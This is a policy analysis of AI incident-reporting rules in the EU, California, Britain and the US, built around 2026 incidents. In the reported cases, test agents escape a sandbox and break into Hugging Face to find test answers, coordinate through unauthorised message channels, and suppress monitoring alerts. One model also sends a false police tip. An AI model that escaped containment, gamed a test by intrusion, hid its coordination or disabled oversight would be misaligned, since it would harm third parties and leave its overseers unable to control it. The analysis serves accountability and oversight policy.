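The EU's reporting duty comes much more from product-safety law than from any think tank. Most of the 2021 definition, the Act's deadlines and the role of national inspectors came from rules for medical devices and other goods, and the Code reused the deadlines. A drafter could have written nearly all of this from the Medical Devices Regulation without having heard of CSET. The law firm act legal points out a resemblance to European data-breach law, but that is weaker evidence of the duty's source than copied wording.

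Data-breach law matters more in California. The working group noted that the legislature had amended the state's breach law several times to cover more kinds of information as new threats appeared. This gave the state a precedent for starting with a short list and adding to it later, though under SB 53 only the legislature can make additions. The group also took its main term, adverse event reporting, from medicine.

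When Senator Scott Wiener expanded the bill in July 2025, he presented it as a way to turn developers' voluntary commitments into law (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models and adopt safety protocols. The final law's findings add that not all developers reported consistently enough, so a company that kept its promises could be at a disadvantage against one that did not. Anthropic supported the bill.

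This explains well why SB 53 makes large developers publish safety frameworks, but it explains poorly why the law makes them report incidents. In July 2023, seven American companies promised the White House that they would let outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Dixon and Frase observed that the commitments did not specify reporting incidents to any outside body. A company could have kept that promise by fixing the problems its customers reported, without telling any official.

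Incident reporting was also too common an idea by 2024 to credit to any one group. Canada's government had proposed in 2022 that companies tell a minister when a high-impact system caused, or was likely to cause, serious harm, and a Brazilian bill contained a similar duty. As Wei and Heim note, China's generative AI rules of August 2023 already required providers to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems. Rules about illegal content may miss many technical failures, however.

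The think tanks therefore seem to have had a modest influence on the two laws. CSET helped make the case for a hybrid system in California, and researchers connected to another proposal took part in both processes. But the EU would have had a reporting duty without either think tank, and California probably would have too.

### What became of CLTR's plan in Britain

CLTR wrote for the British government, so Britain is the fairest place to judge its influence. On 25 September 2025, fifteen months after its paper on incident reporting, CLTR published another on preparing for AI emergencies. It still wanted a law requiring AI companies to report serious incidents to the government. The bill that might contain such a duty had no announced scope, content or consultation date, according to Gevao's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, published by the law firm Burges Salmon.

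CLTR now wanted more than the three modest steps it had requested in 2024. It asked for compulsory reporting by companies, and for emergency powers that would let ministers demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to a model during a crisis. It argued that the government lacked the powers to intervene and relied too heavily on voluntary commitments, which it called "imperfect and fragile".

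The 2024 paper covered everyday failures as well as extreme ones, but the 2025 paper concentrated on security emergencies, such as an attack on critical infrastructure, and took Britain's biological security strategy as its model. A reporting duty limited to such emergencies could exclude the Belgian man's death, which CLTR had cited the year before.

Britain had still not passed such a law by early December 2026. If the man who talked to the chatbot for seven months had lived there, no British AI law would have required the chatbot's developer to report his death to the government.

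## The incidents of 2026 and how the two laws applied to them

Both reporting duties were in force in July 2026, when AI models that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that runs a website for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody was hurt, and the models were only looking for the answers to a test. OpenAI reported the incident to the EU's AI Office. California considered the incident below its reporting threshold.

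### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without naming a culprit. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack that AI agents had carried out from start to finish. An *agent* is a model connected to software that lets it do tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agents had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with the models it offers to the public.

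Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable model that OpenAI had built for research and never meant to release. OpenAI wanted to measure how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so it had weakened their refusals. It ran them in a *sandbox*, an isolated computing environment meant to have no internet access. The agents got out, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions to the test, and broke in to look for them.

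Some of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published in August, reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident, 93% came from those 198. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face days after they had found the right answer, because they believed that the grading software would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the software did not check that, so the continued attacks did not raise their scores.

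The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's August account.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents cause an outage on its network. It fixes some weaknesses and resumes testing |
| 10 July | Agents find a way into Hugging Face accounts, and over the next few days they reach its servers |
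| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| 19 July | OpenAI's monitoring flags unusual activity on its own network |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI takes responsibility in public |
| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to fine providers of general-purpose models |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

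California disputes part of this. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, which opened a lawsuit against OpenAI in November, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI says its own monitoring alerted it.

The difference matters because reporting deadlines run from the day a company finds out. SB 53 allows 15 days from discovery, and the EU's Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the company knows that its model was involved. Based on OpenAI's dates, a report would have been due in California by about 4 August and in the EU by 25 July, if either was due. Some of OpenAI's staff had seen an agent on the internet by late May, but the managers who handled the outage in July did not understand what that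 meant. Neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies who in a company has to understand an incident before the company counts as having discovered it.

### SB 53's four categories, one by one

Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied California's law to the breach within days of OpenAI's announcement, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report, because three of the law's four categories of incident require harm that did not occur and the fourth is hard to satisfy. (Mackenzie Arnold is not the Zachary Arnold who co-wrote CSET's 2021 brief.)

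The category for stolen or altered model weights applies only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Nobody did, so the category would not have applied even if the agents had taken weights.

The category for catastrophic risks fits the agents' conduct better, because the law's list of dangerous conduct includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. But a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Arnold and Llerena found no physical injury and only limited financial harm.

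OpenAI lost control of its models in the ordinary sense of the words, and the state calls the breach a loss of control in its complaint. But SB 53 requires a report only if the loss of control causes death or bodily injury.

That leaves deception, which requires no harm but has three conditions:

- **The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring.** The agents got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. But they may simply have used every means available to solve the task, and in July outsiders did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.
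- **The deception must occur outside a test designed to produce it.** Arnold and Llerena thought the breach arguably met this condition. OpenAI was running a test of hacking skills, but as far as they knew it had not designed the test to see whether agents would attack a real company.
- **The deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.** This was the hardest condition to meet. Better hacking skills make a model more dangerous, but so do most improvements in its abilities, and the breach was a long way from mass injury.

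OpenAI's August account gives the state a somewhat stronger case. It describes agents passing messages to one another through channels OpenAI had not authorised. One agent reasoned that the attack was arguably unauthorised, but was still pursuing the test's goal. This is good evidence that the agents disobeyed OpenAI, but weaker evidence that they deceived it. OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for the world, because it showed that capable agents could get round technical controls and take dangerous actions that nobody had ordered. After saying this publicly, OpenAI would find it awkward to argue that the incident revealed no material increase in risk, though it could still argue that the risk was well short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

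All of this assumes that at least one of the models took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. SB 53 does not require OpenAI to publish how many operations a model took.

California did not pursue the matter. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the state considered the breach below SB 53's reporting threshold. Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told the same newspaper that Governor Newsom should have signed his original bill, SB 1047.

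That bill would probably have covered the breach, because it required developers to report a model that acted on its own even if no one was hurt. SB 53 would have come closer to covering it before September 2025, when the legislature narrowed its categories for loss of control and deception.

Even a compulsory report would have given the state very little new information, because OpenAI's voluntary announcement of 21 July already contained more than the four facts SB 53 requires.

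The announcement still left out much of what outsiders wanted to know. Helen Toner, who co-wrote CSET's 2021 brief and now runs the centre, called for far more detail so that others could learn from the case (Forlini, 2026, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*). Arnold and Llerena listed questions the public could not yet answer, including how long OpenAI had taken to notice the breach and whether it had seen anything similar before. OpenAI answered both in its August report. It had noticed the breach nine days after the first use of Hugging Face accounts, and there had been a warning in May. OpenAI published these answers voluntarily, and SB 53 would not have required them even if the breach had been reportable.

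### OpenAI's report to the AI Office

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report on the breach with the AI Office. An unsigned article, *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*, reports that a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each informed the Commission of their incidents before they became public. If that is right, OpenAI told the Commission on 20 or 21 July, within a day or so of connecting its agents to Hugging Face.

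It is less clear that the AI Act required a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident lists four kinds of harm. Nobody died or was injured, and a website for sharing AI models is unlikely to count as critical infrastructure. The other two kinds are serious harm to property and the infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights. The agents opened five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If any contained personal information about Europeans, the breach might have infringed EU data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. Whether the harm to property was serious would depend on how costly the damage to Hugging Face's servers was.

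In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, the legal scholars Bastians and Herbosch (2026) think the breach was reportable but warn that the Act may not cover future incidents of the same kind. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that the Act required OpenAI to report even this breach.

Much of the doubt comes from the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. OpenAI could argue that the exemption still applied after the agents escaped, because the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype and the company had tried to isolate the test from the real world. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute disagreed in an interview with MLex (2026), arguing that the Act cannot leave a "regulatory black hole" around an experimental agent that has escaped and begun to operate in the real world.

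The exemption is harder to use here because GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. OpenAI described only the other model as a pre-release model, which suggests that Sol was already on the market, where the exemption no longer applies. The research model was behind most of the intrusion, but agents running on Sol copied private test data from Hugging Face. OpenAI might reply that it had never sold the version of Sol with weakened refusals. The argument for reporting would be weaker if the next such incident involved only a model that the company had never released.

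The Commission offered another way around the exemption. It told MLex that a developer's internal use of a model, including the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic had run, might count as placing the model on the market, and that it would decide case by case. This goes further than its published guidance, which covers only some kinds of internal use, and is hard to reconcile with the text of the Act. If every internal test placed a model on the market, the exemption would cover almost nothing, so the Commission would need to explain which tests count and why. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, told MLex that a case-by-case approach did not provide enough legal certainty.

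OpenAI had signed the Code, which also covers incidents during development, so it may have owed a report under the Code even if the Act did not require one. A cautious company would file when its duty to report was unclear, since the form does not count as an admission of wrongdoing. OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that it had to file.

The Commission could not have fined OpenAI in July for failing to report, because its powers to investigate and fine began on 2 August, just under two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It is doubtful that the Commission could use these powers to punish conduct that ended before that date. An incident that a company still had not reported in September would be easier to pursue, because the failure to report would have continued after the powers took effect.

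### Incidents that depended on a company's judgement

OpenAI's report on Hugging Face was an exception. Outsiders learned of other incidents in different ways over the following weeks.

| Incident | How it came to light | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face disclosed it, and OpenAI took responsibility five days later | Yes |
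| OpenAI agents use a German-language website as a message board | News reports around the start of September | No |
| OpenAI agents target RubyGems, a public library of software, in May | Independent security researchers published an account in September | None by 18 September |
| An Anthropic model gains unauthorised access to three organisations during tests | Anthropic disclosed it by the end of July | The Commission knew, but it is not publicly known whether Anthropic filed a formal report |
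| An Anthropic model files 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August | Anthropic disclosed it | Not publicly known |
| An Anthropic model sends a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July | Anthropic noticed in September, told the police in October and disclosed it | Not publicly known |

The German-language website appears to be the public wiki discussed in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026), where agents that were supposed to work separately had left messages for one another. MLex described the episode as a hacking incident, while Euractiv called the site an improvised discussion forum. Hennis judged that the episode fell below the AI Act's threshold for a serious incident. That seems right, because spending an evening removing an AI's messages is a nuisance for a volunteer but hardly serious harm to property.

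A single wiki page can still be useful evidence. According to OpenAI's August account, agents in its own network also began by leaving notes for one another, and these messages later helped them share ways of getting onto the internet and coordinate their attack on Hugging Face. An engineer at another company might therefore want to know about the wiki as an early sign of more dangerous behavior.

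RubyGems is a closer case. The researchers alleged that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a recently discovered security flaw in it. OpenAI replied that it could not confirm that allegation and that its agents had used the library for harmless tasks and to collect public information. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report.

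Euractiv inferred that OpenAI might be reading the reporting duty fairly narrowly. That is plausible, since the company had reported only the worst of its known incidents. But it may also have stayed silent on RubyGems because it believed its agents had done no harm. The Act gives officials no simple way to tell which explanation is right, because the company decides first whether the incident was serious, and it holds the logs.

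In a blog post on 16 September, OpenAI itself described further examples of models taking unexpected actions and announced an internal framework for reporting them faster. But according to Xinhua, the state's complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during tests, and had publicly disclosed only 27 of them. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, such as an agent briefly opening a forbidden web page, but outsiders can't check this without the details.

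None of those 80 losses of control would by itself have been reportable in California unless it killed or injured somebody or met the strict test for deception. Later, in early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Associated Press). This comes closer to meeting the test than the Hugging Face breach did, because disabling a monitor subverts the developer's controls more directly than breaking into another company does. OpenAI would still have to decide whether the agents had used deception and whether this demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

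The 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's model filed on a live State Department website met neither law's definition of an incident. Nobody was injured, filing them did not involve deceiving Anthropic about its own controls, and as far as is known they caused none of the EU's four harms. An official might reasonably have asked a person who filed that many incomplete forms to stop, but neither law appears to have required Anthropic to tell the government that its model had filed them.

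If police had acted on the tip and injured someone, Anthropic might have had to report a serious incident in the EU and a loss of control in California, even though the model's error would have been the same. Anthropic did not notice the tip for about two months, so even SB 53's 24-hour warning would have come too late to call the officers off.

### What Cal OES and the AI Office have received

Very little is public about the reports either office has received. For the AI Office, the clearest case is OpenAI's report on Hugging Face. According to the official quoted on 31 July, both companies had also told the Commission directly about their July incidents. By 18 September, the office had not received formal reports on RubyGems or the German-language website. Earlier that month, the Commission had urged developers to take incident reporting seriously, which suggests it was not satisfied with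 what it was getting.

There appears to be no public record of any company reporting an incident to Cal OES. The agency may still have received reports, since SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law and the first annual summary is not due until 1 January 2027. A company may also have reported something as a precaution, as OpenAI may have done in Brussels. If the summary gives only a total, readers may not be able to tell whether a low number reflects few dangerous incidents or a definition that excludes most of them.

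### California's lawsuit

American officials acted without waiting for a report under SB 53. In early August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the breach and suggested that it might have violated consumer protection and other laws, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama issued a subpoena later that month, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena on 30 September, according to its Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026).

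Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company's non-profit and business arms. The complaint's caption cites two general laws and not SB 53:

- **The Unfair Competition Law** bans unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI promised careful monitoring and secure tests while it knew that its safeguards were inadequate.
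- **The public nuisance law** covers interference with rights that a community shares. Bonta argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who depends on computers connected to the internet.

Neither claim requires 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. These laws also let Bonta seek much more than SB 53's penalty for failing to report. He wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the alleged violations.

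The civil penalties are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. The total could be much higher if the court counted every misleading statement, or every customer who relied on one. A court order to change its testing would probably matter more to a company of OpenAI's size than the penalties.

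The complaint also shows how hard it is to find out about incidents after the fact. It alleges that OpenAI refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of, and that it answered subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages that described selected incidents in general terms. A court has yet to rule on these allegations. But the figure of more than 80 incidents emerged through the state's investigation, even though the state already had an incident-reporting law.

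OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He cited the technical and independent reports the company had published and its new safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Other laboratories, including Anthropic, have had similar incidents. Those incidents may justify suing more companies, but they don't rebut the charge that OpenAI misled people about its own precautions.

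The lawsuit may make other companies less candid. In his case against OpenAI, Bonta cites the company's own October report on disabled monitoring and a later research report on how hard advanced models are to supervise, according to the Associated Press. Critics of compulsory reporting had long warned that frank reports would help people who sue. A rival's lawyer could reasonably conclude that a shorter report is safer. But Bonta also accuses OpenAI of hiding incidents, so failing to disclose them is legally risky too.

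### The Commission's inquiries

On 31 July, senior Commission officials called on developers to have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026). By early September, the Commission had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies and was working with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

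It then sent more specific requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the inquiry on 14 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews story, the AI Office had found the documents the two companies provided voluntarily insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the requests concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Formal requests put more pressure on a company than a voluntary exchange does, because the Commission can fine it for misleading answers.

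The Commission could open formal proceedings next. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that this might happen in December, or in January if the decision slips. Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. A spokesperson publicly confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the companies' replies.

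The people who spoke to Bloomberg suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission pursues that argument, the case would be about how OpenAI and Anthropic prepared for their tests, and the reporting duty might play only a small part. The Commission would also have to address the research exemption. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers were already raising it in October. The Commission had also asked whether the agents had hit any organisations based in the EU. A victim there would at least help to show that the tests had effects in the EU, even if OpenAI ran them in America.

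If the Commission wanted to fine OpenAI, it would probably have a stronger case over failures that continued after 2 August, such as weak monitoring in later tests, than over the July attack itself.

Lawyers disagree about what else the Commission could do. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex that the AI Office could not restrict models on the European market and that its strongest power was to impose fines. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog, lists a power to request, in serious cases, that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Part of the disagreement may be over the word "request", since the provider would still have to carry it out. Withdrawal from sale would also have little effect on a research model that was never on sale.

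The office also has few people for such a complicated case. According to The Next Web, the unit responsible for the new powers had 36 people when the powers took effect in August. To test OpenAI's explanation of the July breach, the unit would have to understand what hundreds of agents did over several days, and most of the evidence would come from the company under investigation.

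## Proposed changes to the reporting rules after July 2026

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. On 21 August 2026, a month after it took responsibility for the breach at Hugging Face, it asked California to make the law stricter. Researchers soon proposed wider changes, and the White House told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately. None of these efforts appears to have created a new legal duty to report by early December.

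### OpenAI's request to California

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI requested two requirements for developers. They would have to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that a model could not get round their internal controls. OpenAI defined a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

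SB 53 already covers frontier models still in testing, but it sets no standard for how closely developers must monitor them. The 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that monitors its models badly may never have to report anything. OpenAI's proposal would address that weakness, but it is less clear whether the state would learn what the monitoring found, because OpenAI emphasised monitoring and security more than reporting.

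The safeguards are expensive. OpenAI described its own as "substantial engineering work" that caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The executive Darren Kimura said competitors may be less able to absorb such costs, so stricter rules could help OpenAI keep its lead. The rules would affect few small companies, since few can afford to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. But SB 53's reporting duty applies to frontier developers of any size, and the cost would be hardest to bear for a start-up that had just crossed the threshold.

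Senator Scott Wiener thought Newsom should have signed the broader SB 1047, which could have required reporting the theft of a dangerous model even if the theft injured nobody. OpenAI's definition would not cover such a theft.

The legislature had little time to act on the request before its session ended on 31 August. The next session opens on 7 December. At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described California's definition of a critical safety incident as narrow, and judged that no AI agent's escape had clearly met it.

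### Which events companies would have to report

Under SB 53, when a company catches a model deceiving it, the company must decide whether the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Often nobody can tell without an investigation. Arnold and Llerena object that a report is supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before reporting.

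Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of the events most likely to change what the government or the public understands about AI risks. An event might qualify because it was unexpected, because it revealed advanced abilities in biology or hacking, or because it exposed a failure of safety or security. Model theft and loss of control would be reportable even if they harmed nobody. California requires only four facts in each report, so they think it can ask for reports on more events. The state could reserve longer reports for the worst events.

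The drawback is that a company would have to judge what is surprising. OpenAI might have seen agents leaving notes for one another as a curiosity in May but as a warning in July. Arnold and Llerena would therefore give an agency limited power to refine the list by adding new kinds of event as they appeared and removing old ones once they were well understood. SB 53 leaves such changes to the legislature. The yearly review by California's Department of Technology concerns which models and developers the law covers, so it may not include the list of incidents.

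*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara for the research organisation GovAI, makes seven recommendations. The first is to make companies report near misses, and the second is to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The second would change more in the EU than in California, because SB 53 has no general exemption for research.

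Any law on near misses needs a workable definition, and three federal agencies published one in October: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). According to Hoefer, their guidance defines a *control incident* as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the controls its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the company is affected. A *control near-miss* is an event that stopped short of this but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it.

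The agencies distinguish control incidents from cases where someone else has manipulated the model. If an agent emails its owner's files to a stranger because it followed instructions hidden in a web page, the attacker is the primary cause, so this is not a control incident. It is a control incident if the agent bypasses a restriction and emails the files to finish its task sooner.

The three definitions would cover rather different events:

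| Event | OpenAI's definition | Federal control incident | Arnold and Llerena's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents disable OpenAI's own monitoring | Probably not, because it exposes no other organisation's information | Yes | Yes |
| A model files 20 visa applications on a live government website | Probably not, because the form was public | Probably | Probably |
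| A spy copies a model's weights but has not used them | No, because the model did nothing | No | Yes |
| A chatbot encourages a lonely man to take his own life | No | Probably not | Perhaps, if it shows a safety failure |

### What would follow a report

GovAI's third recommendation is to require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face breach because OpenAI allowed it. GovAI finds that such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited. An investigator with compulsory powers, like the one CSET had proposed, could demand the missing records, but it would need expert staff and access to some of a company's most valuable secrets.

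Arnold and Llerena also want officials to have investigative powers, since officials may not know what to ask until after an incident. Their own questions about the breach included how hard the sandbox was to escape, what incentives the test gave the agents, and how much effort it took to regain control. An escape from a well-built sandbox would be more worrying for people outside OpenAI than an easy escape from a badly built one, which might mean that OpenAI needed better engineers.

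The fourth recommendation is more reliable *attribution*, which means identifying which model took an action and who was running it. After Hugging Face disclosed its breach, the public waited five days to learn whose agents had carried it out. Developers could attach an identifier to their agents' internet traffic, but an escaped agent might drop the identifier, and websites could use it to block agents that were doing nothing wrong.

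Fifth, GovAI would specify what data developers must preserve. This would help developers explain incidents they discover late, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Logs take up storage and raise privacy problems, though far fewer when they record a company's own tests rather than customers' conversations.

GovAI's sixth recommendation is to try out *safe harbours*, which protect companies from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. For example, a regulator might promise not to fine a company for an incident it reports fully within ten days, unless the company was reckless.

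The last recommendation covers what happens once the cause of an incident is known. Developers would have to plan repairs, someone would check that they made them, and other companies would learn the lessons. An official required to review OpenAI's repairs after the early July outage might have asked whether they were enough, but would have had to be quick and well informed to stop the attack on Hugging Face days later.

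Companies could share some lessons without a new law. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) called for timely warnings, including about loss of control, to the people who could act on them.

All this takes longer than 15 days. Arnold and Llerena suggest that where a full report would distract engineers from containing an incident, the law could require only a simple notice at first. The company would submit a thorough report when it had resolved the incident, or when officials requested it. The EU's Code already works roughly this way. California requires a short report but no final one, so it would only need to add the second step.

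### What the White House has asked for

Anthropic's 20 visa applications prompted the first federal demand for AI incident reporting. On 9 October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately and repair any harm. Aydogan (2026) reports in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the task force called this a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but specified no penalties.

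The task force held its first official meeting six days later. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the meeting began a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, so the period should end in mid-February 2027. Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, is to build a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

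| Federal step in 2026 | What it asks for | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord with AI companies, 29 September | Outside audits and safeguards | No, though President Trump calls it "morally binding" |
| Task force's demand, 9 October | Immediate disclosure and repair | The task force says so, but it has named no penalty |
| Michael's reporting system, assigned by 15 October | Early warnings from laboratories | Not yet in place |
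| Practices from NIST, the NSA and CISA, 16 October | Secure logs, analysis of causes, and reports on incidents and near misses | No |
| Task force's advice to agencies, 12 November | Lenient treatment of companies that report in good faith | No |
| Deadlines under the accord, 3 December | Outside safety auditors hired by the end of the month, among other goals | No |

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) also describes the accord behind the December deadlines as non-binding. A task force cannot normally create a legal duty by issuing a statement. Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report their agents' escapes. Companies may still comply because they have other reasons to stay on good terms with the federal government.

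In November the task force changed its approach and urged agencies to allow at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility for companies that voluntarily report cybersecurity weaknesses and incidents in good faith, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). It also wanted clearer reporting rules with less overlap.

Accounts differ on whom the proposed leniency would help. 金融界's *白宫呼吁放宽责任追究 鼓励AI企业上报安全事件* (2026), which cites an unnamed official, presents it as an incentive for AI developers and a reversal of October's threats. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), relaying Reuters, describes a meeting about encouraging banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks on them. Leniency is easier to justify for a bank that AI agents have attacked than for the company whose agents attacked it. Participants also discussed national standards for developers'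 own incident reports, but EconoTimes does not report that any rule was adopted.

### Three bills in Congress

Congress could make reporting compulsory. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which includes the reporting of serious incidents, according to the software vendor RadarFirst. Trahan's revised version would set no binding federal safety standards, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the publication Transformer.

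Transformer also describes two other proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model. That would let officials step in earlier, but release approval alone would not have stopped the Hugging Face breach, which involved a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against others. An evaluator might see an escape without waiting for a report, but liability would give the company another reason not to report one. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none is law.

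None of the bills would override stronger state laws, so SB 53 would remain in force. A federal duty could replace reports to Cal OES only if Cal OES designated the federal standard as at least substantially equivalent to California's. The agency would need to compare the incidents each standard covers as well as the deadlines. For example, a federal rule limited to break-ins at other companies would not cover a model that helped someone make a nerve agent.

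SB 53 also allows Cal OES to designate federal guidance documents. If it designated the October practices, which are voluntary, a developer that chose to follow them and then broke them would violate California law. The practices probably don't qualify as they stand, because they concern agents in training and evaluation and wouldn't cover many of the harms in SB 53.

### Reporting beyond frontier developers

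New York's RAISE Act, like SB 53, regulates the companies that train the largest models. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue that this leaves out much of the danger. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available models running on local computers could power a worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads itself from one device to another. By early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of AI agent tools. Half of the downloaded agents were designed to operate in unconstrained environments.

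A computing threshold is a poor measure of the risk from such agents. A small model that can move money between accounts may do more damage than a much larger one that only answers questions about recipes. Matias and Zhang would therefore judge risk by how independently an agent acts, where people use it and what tools it has.

The proposals would also spread reporting across the supply chain, because the developer of a model with public weights can't see what happens on other people's computers. Criminals who released a worm like the one in Toronto would be unlikely to report it, and the infected hospital, its software supplier or the company that rented out the computers might notice it first. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* takes a similarly broad view of security, and asks governments to require developers, hosting services, deployers and users to secure the systems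 they control.

A duty this broad would cover many small businesses, and several of them might report the same worm. Matias and Zhang call for infrastructure that makes reporting cheaper, and for standards for reports and post-incident analysis. They also warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, can give it an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that scientists have no reliable way to minimise this. Investigators should therefore not rely on an agent's own explanation of what it did.

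### Europe's research exemption and Britain's compact

To adopt GovAI's second recommendation in full, the EU would probably have to amend the AI Act's exemption for pre-release research. The Commission prefers to judge internal tests case by case, which requires no new law, but courts may not accept this approach. Fischer and Presta point to a similar weakness in the Commission's guidelines, which treat cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

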